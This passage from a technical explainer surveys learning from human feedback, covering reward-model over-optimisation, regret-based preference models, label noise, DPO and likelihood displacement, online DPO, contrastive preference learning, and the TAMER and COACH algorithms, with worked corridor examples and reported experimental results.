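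Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Training selects for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and some of the highest scores are errors. A reward model that is accurate on average over ordinary behaviour can therefore still be a poor training target.

The 2017 method corrects errors in the learned reward by asking the person for new comparisons throughout training. If the learner starts bumping against a wall, the person is shown clips of this and will prefer almost anything else. Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

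Many later systems work from a fixed set of recordings and labels, so they can't ask again. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, measured how a policy does with and without a reward model in that setting. They pretrained a policy on recordings of simulated robots that carried no reward, then fine-tuned it with 2,000 comparisons that a program derived from the true reward. One version learned from a Bradley–Terry reward model and the other from the comparisons alone. The average true scores were 714 and 847 for a four-legged robot, 601 and 795 for a two-legged walker, and 537 and 622 for a "cheetah". (Another table in the paper gives the walker 763 instead of 795, which leaves the order the same.)

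Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of reward models to over-optimisation, but their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the models barely distinguish good behaviour from bad. In their plots of learned against true rewards on two walker tasks, the learned rewards bunched in the middle of the range. A policy trained on such rewards would do poorly even if it exploited no errors in the model. A cleaner test for over-optimisation would track both rewards during training and check whether the true reward starts to fall while the predicted reward keeps rising.

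Researchers in 2026 have several partial remedies. Yang and colleagues list work that regularises the reward model, changes how the policy represents whole sequences of behaviour, or guards against the worst reward function consistent with the labels. Other methods, following DPO, do not use a separate reward model. Over-optimisation remains a problem where labels are few, and Pan and colleagues warned in October 2026 that any error in the reward model passes directly into the policy.

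### Total reward or good decisions

The method so far assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this misdescribes how people choose. Their example is two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while nothing has yet lowered it in the first. Most people would presumably still prefer the second clip.

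They propose instead that people judge how good the decisions were. The *regret* of an action is how much worse it is than the best available action, assuming perfect play afterwards, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. In the original corridor, with a reward of −1 per step, a clip that moves from cell 4 to cell 6 and one that moves from cell 4 to cell 2 both have a total reward of −2. If people judge by total reward, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. But the clip that moves right has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4, because it spends two steps moving away from the goal and needs two more to get back to cell 4. If people judge by regret, the clip that moves right has a 98% chance of being preferred.

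To see which reading fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward reading and 0.57 for the regret reading, which means the models gave the choices people made a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither reading predicts individual answers well.

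The choice between the regret and total-reward readings mattered most when there were few labels. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret reading led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both readings always did. The researchers had added some of the pairs solely to help the total-reward reading, which without them did worse than a random policy.

The choice of reading changes what the system learns. Under the total-reward reading, adding 2 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. The answers therefore can't be used to tell a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1. In the corridor these are opposite tasks, because a learner that earns +1 per step does best by never reaching the goal. The problem disappears if every run has the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect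 that this is one reason researchers so often fix the length, as Christiano and colleagues did. The regret reading avoids the problem because a change in reward that alters the best action also alters the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. However, the regret reading takes more computation, because the system must estimate perfect play under each candidate reward. It also assumes that the person can recognise perfect play.

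A year later, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens when people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by total reward. The network then learns an approximation of the advantage under perfect play, which in the corridor is 0 for going right and −2 for going left. Using this as the reward leads to the same best policy. Each step's score already shows which action is right, because the person looked ahead when judging, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to carry back from later steps to earlier ones.

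This may explain why the standard method works so well even though its assumption fits people poorly. Errors in the learned scores can cause a problem, though. The best action in each state should score exactly 0, but if going right from cell 4 scores 0.1 and going back from cell 5 scores −0.05, the learner gains 0.05 on every round trip and can circle forever. Knox and colleagues recommend simply taking the action with the highest score in each state, which avoids this problem.

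The raters in 2017 had instructions to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, which favoured total reward. The Enduro result suggests they didn't follow these instructions entirely, because giving credit for approaching a car you haven't yet passed is a judgement about the future.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to apply a given preference model brought their answers close to it. When people had to apply the training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Rewording the question without training people helped only in some settings.

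Other researchers have proposed readings between total reward and regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the reward in the clip to the value the person expects from the state where the clip ends, so a wrong belief about what comes next can affect her choice. *SP3O* (2026) bases its reading on the idea that people extrapolate from a clip without knowing what perfect play would be. The dispute has mattered less for language models, because most training compares single answers, for which the readings largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more once models learn from comparisons of longer, multi-step work.

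### Labels that contradict the reward

All of these readings allow for some wrong answers, but the error rate can be far above the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Yang and colleagues checked human comparisons in two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, compared with about 50% for random labels.

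Careless labelling alone doesn't push the expected disagreement rate above 50%. A higher rate could still arise by chance if there were few comparisons. Random labelling would produce a rate of 60% or more about once in 35 tries with 100 comparisons, and practically never with 1,000. If the excess isn't due to chance, it has a systematic cause. People may have misunderstood the task, or they may have judged something other than the total reward in the clip, such as whether the hand was about to drop the pen. In the second case, part of the disagreement isn't noise, though Yang and colleagues treat all of it that way.

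Policies trained on these labels still performed reasonably well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second. But for the pen tasks it also relied partly on cloning the recorded actions, so the scores don't show how much the comparisons contributed. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, the researchers flipped correct labels on purpose. Performance declined gradually at first, then dropped for every comparison-based method they tested as the share of flipped labels neared 50%.

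For language models, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10% more flipped labels can lower a model's win rate by 30%. Their own remedy extends the allowance from 2017. If a label has a probability ε of being flipped, the chance of the recorded answer is

(1 − ε) P + ε (1 − P)

The 10% allowance is the same formula with ε fixed at 0.05, since half of all random answers are right. Xu and colleagues estimate ε for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, the predictability of their text, and the gap between the model's scores for them. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no influence on training, and a pair with a higher ε pushes training in the opposite direction. Because the estimate relies partly on the model's scores, it could treat an early mistake by the model as a mistake by the labeller.

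Another approach is to estimate each labeller's reliability. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a trust value for each labeller. A labeller who guesses gets a value near zero, and one who consistently picks the worse clip gets a negative value, which reverses her answers and makes them useful. But the labels fit equally well if every trust value and the whole reward change sign together. The researchers resolve this by assuming that reliable labellers outnumber the contrary ones. In synthetic tests where that was true, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time. If most of the people who judged the robot hand shared the same misunderstanding, it would choose the wrong sign.

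Pan and colleagues point out that when error rates vary from case to case, they generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. Their method therefore uses a small set of clean labels, for example from an expert's audit, to estimate how often the other labels mark good answers as bad and bad answers as good. The method applies to judgements of single answers, not to comparisons. For the robot hand, even a small audit would help. If experts agreed with the original labellers rather than the reward formula, the formula would need fixing, and flipping the labels would make things worse.

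## Fitting the policy directly to comparisons: DPO against reward models

Standard training uses a reward model only to train the policy, and DPO omits it. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry model and KL penalty, and derived a supervised loss that trains the policy directly.

### Deriving the loss

Standard training optimizes the policy π to maximize its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from ρ, the language model before preference training.

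1. Solve this problem for an arbitrary reward r. For prompt x, the best policy gives answer y the probability

   π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

   where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this policy π*, the objective for any policy π works out as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

2. Rearrange the formula to give the reward in terms of its best policy:

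   r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*, r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)).

4. Choose the policy that makes people's recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the loss is

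   L(π) = − Σ log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

The cancellation in step 3 makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Training needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two recorded answers. The policy generates no text during training, and the pairs can come from any source, including a user's edits to a draft.

The setting β controls how far the probabilities must move. For the formula to predict an 88% preference, the implicit rewards must differ by 2. With β = 0.1, the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. This factor applies to the probabilities of whole texts, and spread over an answer of 200 words, it is a change of about 10% per word.

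Rafailov and colleagues ran early tests of DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

### What an update does to the probabilities

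For each comparison, DPO changes the policy's parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The part in square brackets pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The σ factor measures how badly the policy currently ranks the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the preferred answer leads by 2, and 0.88 if that answer trails by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate if training omits this factor.

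For a given starting model, the DPO loss on a comparison depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't determine how much probability goes to other answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the model gives 50% (A), 30% (B) and 20% (C), and a person prefers A to B. Training could end at 75%, 7.5% and 17.5%, or at 10%, 1% and 89%. A is ten times as likely as B in both cases, so the loss is the same, even though A has become much less likely in the second. An explicit KL penalty would be larger in the second case, where the divergence from the starting model is 1.13 rather than 0.18. Reinforcement learning measures that penalty on answers sampled from the policy, so a drift towards C would increase it. DPO is derived from an objective that includes the penalty, but its loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset.

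If the model stored a separate score for each answer, the second outcome would never happen. Each update would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so A's probability could only rise. In a neural network, however, the answers share parameters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this sharing can lower the preferred answer's probability, an effect it calls *likelihood displacement*.

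A language model scores each possible next word by combining an internal vector with a vector for that word. A toy version replaces the vectors with single numbers and multiplies them, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. To favour "No" over "Never", training can lower the internal number, because this reduces the score of "Never" twice as fast as the score of "No". But it also raises the score of "Yes". If the model starts at 5% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Never", lowering the internal number by 2 reduces "No" to 24% and raises "Yes" to 76%.

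Razin and colleagues observed this displacement in real models, even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained most were variants such as lower-case "yes".

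Harmful displacement matters most in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Displacement was worst for pairs of answers that the model represents similarly. Removing those pairs from the data prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a behaviour-cloning term for the preferred answers.

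Lowering the probability of an answer that is already unlikely causes another problem. When training lowers one word's probability, it raises the other words' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely word gains the most and other unlikely words lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and finds that it is stronger when the rejected response is less likely. When the preferred and rejected words follow the same text, raising the preferred word's score cancels the effect. Once two long answers diverge, the increases and decreases apply after different texts and no longer cancel exactly.

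Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the result in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, using a small model and a public set of comparisons. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 on average, making them about 150,000 times less likely. Rejected answers fell by 26.4 and unrelated ones by 27.6, while the model's own most likely output rose by 5.9. Training still succeeded by the measure DPO optimises, because the gap between preferred and rejected answers widened by 14.5. Mouiche and Bahi's method weakens the push on a rejected answer once it is improbable. With this change, the gap widened by only 8.5 to 8.9, but preferred answers became slightly more likely.

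This kind of decline rarely reverses on its own. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss cut that figure to 4.21%. It is less clear that such changes make better models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

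### Does a reward model add anything?

One simple argument against using a reward model is that it can't contain anything about people's preferences that isn't already in the comparisons, because engineers compute it from them. Having it score new answers doesn't help either, because no person has judged those answers. By this reasoning, the extra step can only preserve the information or lose some of it, so it is a waste of effort.

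*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy against it, produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. In practice the two-stage method usually performs better, so Swamy and colleagues looked for the reason using small language models that summarise Reddit posts.

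To make the comparison fair, both routes used the DPO loss and differed only in their training pairs. The direct route used the human comparisons. The other route used the same comparisons to train a reward model, starting from the same model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward-model scores became a new training pair. The reward-model route clearly performed better. It could even improve a policy that DPO had already trained on those comparisons, without further human input.

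Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- More data might make the search for a good policy easier, even if the data contain nothing new. But nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries barely changed the results.
- DPO might stay less close to the starting model. But both routes used the same regulariser, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.
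- A reward model might make better use of varied data. But when all the training summaries came from one model, a reward model could still improve the DPO policy.
- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so this explanation only raises the question of why they learn better in the first place.

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training tends to find simple functions first, so a few comparisons are enough to learn a decent reward model. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal under some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to search all policies. The reward model helps by narrowing the search, even though it adds no information about people's preferences.

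In the corridor, for example, a few clips that reached cell 10 were enough for the reward-model route. A table-based policy that learns directly from comparisons needs evidence about whether to go left or right in each of the nine cells. Swamy and colleagues make the same point with a maze.

If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were two words long, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The second replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge that knows the human-written summary could copy it, so writing is no harder than judging, and the reward model brought no gain.

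Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. And a reward model without access to the human summary may predict ROUGE-L too poorly to help, however hard or easy the summaries are to write. Stronger evidence comes from reward models much smaller than the policy, which picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, as one would expect if judging is simple. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

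### When the networks can't represent the truth

The theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same things. In practice, what they can express often differs. OpenAI's InstructGPT work, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out whether DPO or a separate reward model gives the better policy when the reward model can't represent the true reward, the policy network can't represent the best policy, or both. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judged policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

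| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Which route wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Neither; both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | The reward model, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | A tie if both networks can express the same rewards; otherwise it depends on the task |

When only the policy network is too limited, reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model still finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts people's choices, which may not be the one with the highest reward. When only the reward model is too limited, its errors lead reinforcement learning to a worse policy, and DPO avoids those errors.

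Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2-large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last parts. The winners matched the table, which confirms the logic on one small task, but an engineer can't use this result to work out which row applies to a new project.

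There is some reason to expect the case in the second row more often than the one in the third. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy chooses one word at a time, so the probability it gives each word must also reflect how well the answer is likely to continue. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's task harder for a network of the same size.

### The sample-size gap

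Even when the policy and the reward model can both represent the correct solution, DPO may need more comparisons than fitting a reward model. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy writes two words and the reward for the first word depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit the irrelevance of the other features, but a DPO policy can't, because the probability of the first word also depends on what is likely to follow, which can involve all d features.

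They measured the squared error in the predicted difference in reward between two answers, averaged over the n comparisons in the data. For DPO it shrinks like d/n. For the best reward learner it shrinks like k log d / n. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 comparisons, the orders of magnitude (ignoring constants) are

DPO: 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1

best reward learner: 10 × 6.9 / 10,000 ≈ 0.007

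That is about a 14-fold gap, but the best reward learner isn't practical because it has to find which 10 of the 1,000 features matter, out of about 10²³ possible sets. A method that runs in reasonable time has a guarantee of √0.007, or about 0.08, barely better than DPO's 0.1.

Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can't beat its rate holds only when n is at least on the order of d², which here means a million comparisons. At that size DPO's error is about 0.001, the best reward learner's is 0.00007, and the practical method's guarantee is 0.008, which is worse than DPO's error. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the advantage over DPO is proved only for the best reward learner, which nobody could run at this scale.

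Shi and colleagues trained the same small language model both as a reward model and with DPO, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO model, especially with few comparisons.

### Online DPO

The original DPO is *offline*, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. In *online DPO*, the current policy writes new answers, a judge picks the better ones, the policy trains on these pairs, and the cycle repeats. If probability drifts to a bad answer that was in none of the earlier pairs, the policy will soon write that answer and the judge will reject it. DAgger makes a similar change to behaviour cloning by collecting labels on the learner's own behaviour.

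Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed the benefit of online DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If the starting model rarely writes the kinds of answers the best policy would give, a fixed dataset from that model contains little information about them, however large it is. In online DPO, each round moves the policy closer to those answers, so the next round of comparisons is more informative. If C measures how poorly the starting model covers the best policy's answers, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons offline and C ln(1/ε) online. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 C against 4.6 C, again ignoring constants. The result holds for a simple class of policies and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

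The judge in this analysis supplies fresh, true preferences, but in most large experiments the judge is a model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat requests, with an existing reward model choosing the best and worst answers. They also trained it on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same prompt. The "semi-online" version of DPO refreshed the model that writes the answers only once every ten updates.

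| Training | Chat win rate, GPT-4 judge (%) | Chat win rate, GPT-4o judge (%) | Math500 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 |

The offline pairs also came from the model as it was at the start of training, and the same reward model ranked them, so the large gap between offline and online DPO on chat must come from refreshing the answers during training. Online DPO also matched or beat GRPO, so much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over DPO came from using fresh answers. Refreshing them every ten updates gave nearly all of the benefit. However, the chat scores come from AI judges, and the methods could rank differently with other models or tasks.

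*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had already found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at identifying which of two answers people preferred, but wrote worse answers. Learning to rank recorded answers apparently doesn't ensure that a policy writes good ones.

Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can still fall short of reinforcement learning on a good reward model when the policy network can't represent the best policy, even with a carefully designed way of choosing which answers to compare. But when neither the policy network nor the reward network can represent the truth and both can express the same rewards, online DPO beats both offline DPO and the reward-model route on some tasks. Fresh human judgements also take time and money, which offline DPO saves.

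### Contrastive preference learning for multi-step control

DPO requires the two answers to share a prompt, so that terms depending only on the prompt cancel. Two clips of a robot usually start and end in different states, so the corresponding terms don't cancel. If people compare clips by total reward, each clip's reward equals the sum of its advantages plus the value of its first state minus the value of its last, so the policy alone doesn't determine which clip they should prefer.

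*Contrastive preference learning*, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by adopting the regret reading of Knox and colleagues, in which people judge how good the decisions were. The state values then drop out. If the learner also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, the advantage of an action under the best policy is α log π(a | s), where α sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

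P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α Σ₁ log π(a | s) − α Σ₂ log π(a | s))

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip (leaving out a discount factor). The policy can be fitted to this directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

If a corridor policy goes right with probability 0.9 in every cell and α is 1, the two moves from cell 4 to cell 6 have probability 0.81, and the two moves from cell 4 to cell 2 have probability 0.01. The formula then gives a probability of 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%, that a person will prefer the first clip. Training on that preference raises the probability of going right in cells 4 and 5, as behaviour cloning on the first clip would, and also lowers the probability of going left in cells 4 and 3.

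DPO has no reinforcement learning step to carry credit from the goal back to earlier states, so the person has to credit a step to the right in cell 2 for the progress it makes. If she judges only what happens within the clip, she will call most clips far from the goal a tie, and the policy will learn little about those states. A reward model would handle answers of that kind better.

The loss also shares a weakness with DPO. It depends only on the difference between the two sums, so the actions in both clips can become less likely. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the second sum by a number below 1, so that lowering both sums equally raises the loss.

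### Flipped labels

As in reward-model training, a wrong label has the most effect when it contradicts a confident, correct ranking. If the policy correctly favours an answer by an implicit reward margin of 2, a flipped label produces a gradient about seven times as large as a correct label would.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage by flipping up to 40% of the labels in two datasets before training a model with 1 billion parameters. A pair's features, such as the length of its answers, determined whether they flipped its label, so the errors were systematic. On HH_Golden, where the preferred and rejected answers differ a lot, the results for plain DPO were:

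| Labels flipped | Ranking accuracy (%) | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 26.9 |

With 10% of labels flipped, the policy still ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, but its own answers lost to the starting model's about two-thirds of the time, a decline that would have been hard to detect from ranking accuracy alone.

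The results differed on UltraFeedback, the other dataset. Accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, but the win rate never dropped below 56% and was back at 64% with 40% of labels flipped. The effect of errors therefore appears to depend on the data. The version of DPO that estimates each pair's chance of being flipped kept a win rate of 79% on HH_Golden at the highest error rate. But it had an advantage, because it checked for errors related to length, the kind Xu and colleagues had created. They didn't run the reward-model route on the same labels, so the experiment can't show which route is less affected by errors.

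### What open models use

Developers of open language models often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 describes light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In both recipes, DPO is an adjustment stage that takes fairly little compute, and reinforcement learning is used for training in which the model has to learn from its own attempts.

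## Learning from a trainer's approval: TAMER and COACH

A trainer can give evaluative feedback on a single behaviour, whereas a comparison requires two. A person can often teach a simple behaviour in minutes by pressing a button. An approving press can mean several things, and the best-known algorithms for learning from presses (TAMER, COACH and Advise) are based on different interpretations of it.

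### TAMER: predicting the trainer's presses

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It repeats three steps:

1. A model predicts how the trainer would respond to each available action, and the learner takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. The trainer presses a key to reward or punish, or does nothing.
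3. If she pressed a key, the model adjusts its parameters to bring its prediction closer to her response. If she did nothing, the model stays as it is.

Suppose the corridor learner keeps these predictions in a table that starts at zero, and moves an entry a fifth of the way towards the value of each new press. The learner goes left in cell 4 and the trainer punishes it, which counts as −1. The prediction for going left falls to −0.2, while the one for going right is still 0, so next time the learner goes right. Knox and Stone found that this provided enough exploration in their tasks without any random moves, because punishment leads the learner to try another action. Punishment doesn't help the learner find a good action that the trainer is unaware of.

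TAMER does not add up future approval. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when she judges it, so her feedback labels the action directly and the learner does not need to look ahead. Ignoring future approval also prevents the loops that can arise when a learner treats praise as reward and repeats actions to collect more of it.

However, TAMER then doesn't carry credit back to earlier steps, whereas reinforcement learning on a reward model does. If a trainer rewards only the step into cell 10, a learner that stores its predictions in a table learns only about cell 9. Feedback can change predictions for other states only through shared parameters. In Tetris, Knox and Stone's model scored each placement of a piece by how it changed features of the board, so one piece of feedback altered the predictions for all placements with similar effects.

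After two practice runs each, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the closest comparable algorithm needed 120 games to reach 50. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

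Another 19 people taught learners to play Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock between two hills to build enough speed to reach the top. In the first five attempts, their learners did better than a reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for 20 attempts, and after that they did about as well. The five worst trainers' learners did somewhat worse than the algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

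### Which action was the press for?

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so the trainer could respond to each placement. The car in Mountain Car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time the trainer saw a mistake and pressed the key.

TAMER handles this by assuming that each press is about a single action and spreading the credit according to how likely each recent action is to be the one. The engineer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. Knox and Stone always gave delays under 0.2 seconds a probability of zero, since people can't react that fast, and for Mountain Car they treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses just as a step ends, the credit works out as follows:

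| When the action took place | Share of the credit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 |

The second row gets a smaller share than the third because only 0.1 seconds of its step falls inside the window. TAMER weights its predictions for these actions by the same shares, compares the total with the actual press, and adjusts each prediction in proportion to its share. A harmless action that happened next to a mistake therefore receives part of the penalty. This error tends to average out if the same action also occurs away from the mistake.

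### The same walk, scored differently

TAMER's model predicts the trainer's response from only the state and the action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so they chose a model that keeps adjusting to new feedback, but they did not test this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's scores for a behaviour depend on how the learner behaved before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid by the shortest route that avoided some green cells. After every step, the worker scored the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For the first two walks it was bad (straight through the green cells), alright (avoiding them by a detour) or good (the shortest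 permitted route), depending on the worker's group. The third walk was the alright one for every group, and the researchers compared the groups' scores for its first step.

| Dog's first two walks | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback *policy-dependent*. Tiredness can't explain why people praised the same step in one group and punished it in the others, though it could explain earlier researchers' observation that trainers praise less over time.

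The experiment only partly supports MacGlashan and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. A dog that always takes the detour is doing exactly what its policy does on average, so its advantage is zero, yet its trainers gave it the lowest mean score. They seem to have compared its behavior with both the best route and its own past, since a comparison with the best route alone would have produced the same score in every group.

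### COACH: the person as critic

COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", is MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for policy-dependent feedback. In an ordinary *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second learned function that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. When she gives feedback f on action a in state s, the policy's parameters θ change by

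Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose θ is the log-odds of going right in cell 4, the policy goes right half the time, and α is 1. If the learner goes right and the trainer gives +1, θ rises by 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to 62%. A punishment of −1 would lower it to 38%. With f fixed at 1 and the person's own action in place of the learner's, this would be the behaviour-cloning update.

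If f equals the advantage, the average update is a step in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, so COACH has the same convergence guarantees as *policy-gradient* methods, which climb to a local optimum. The trainer doesn't have to get the zero point right, because the probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, and adding the same amount to the feedback for every action there therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Adding extra feedback only for a favourite action does bias the update.

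Advantage feedback also fits the way professional animal trainers work. They praise a good action less as it becomes a habit, respond more strongly to larger improvements, and reward a mediocre action at first but punish it once the animal can do better. TAMER assumes that a given action always deserves the same response, so it can misinterpret all three patterns.

For fast tasks, COACH assumes a fixed delay between an action and the feedback on it. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of the gradients for past actions. At every step, COACH multiplies the existing sum by a number λ before adding the newest gradient. It multiplies the whole trace by the feedback, so the feedback also changes the probabilities of earlier actions.

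### Teaching a robot with a game controller

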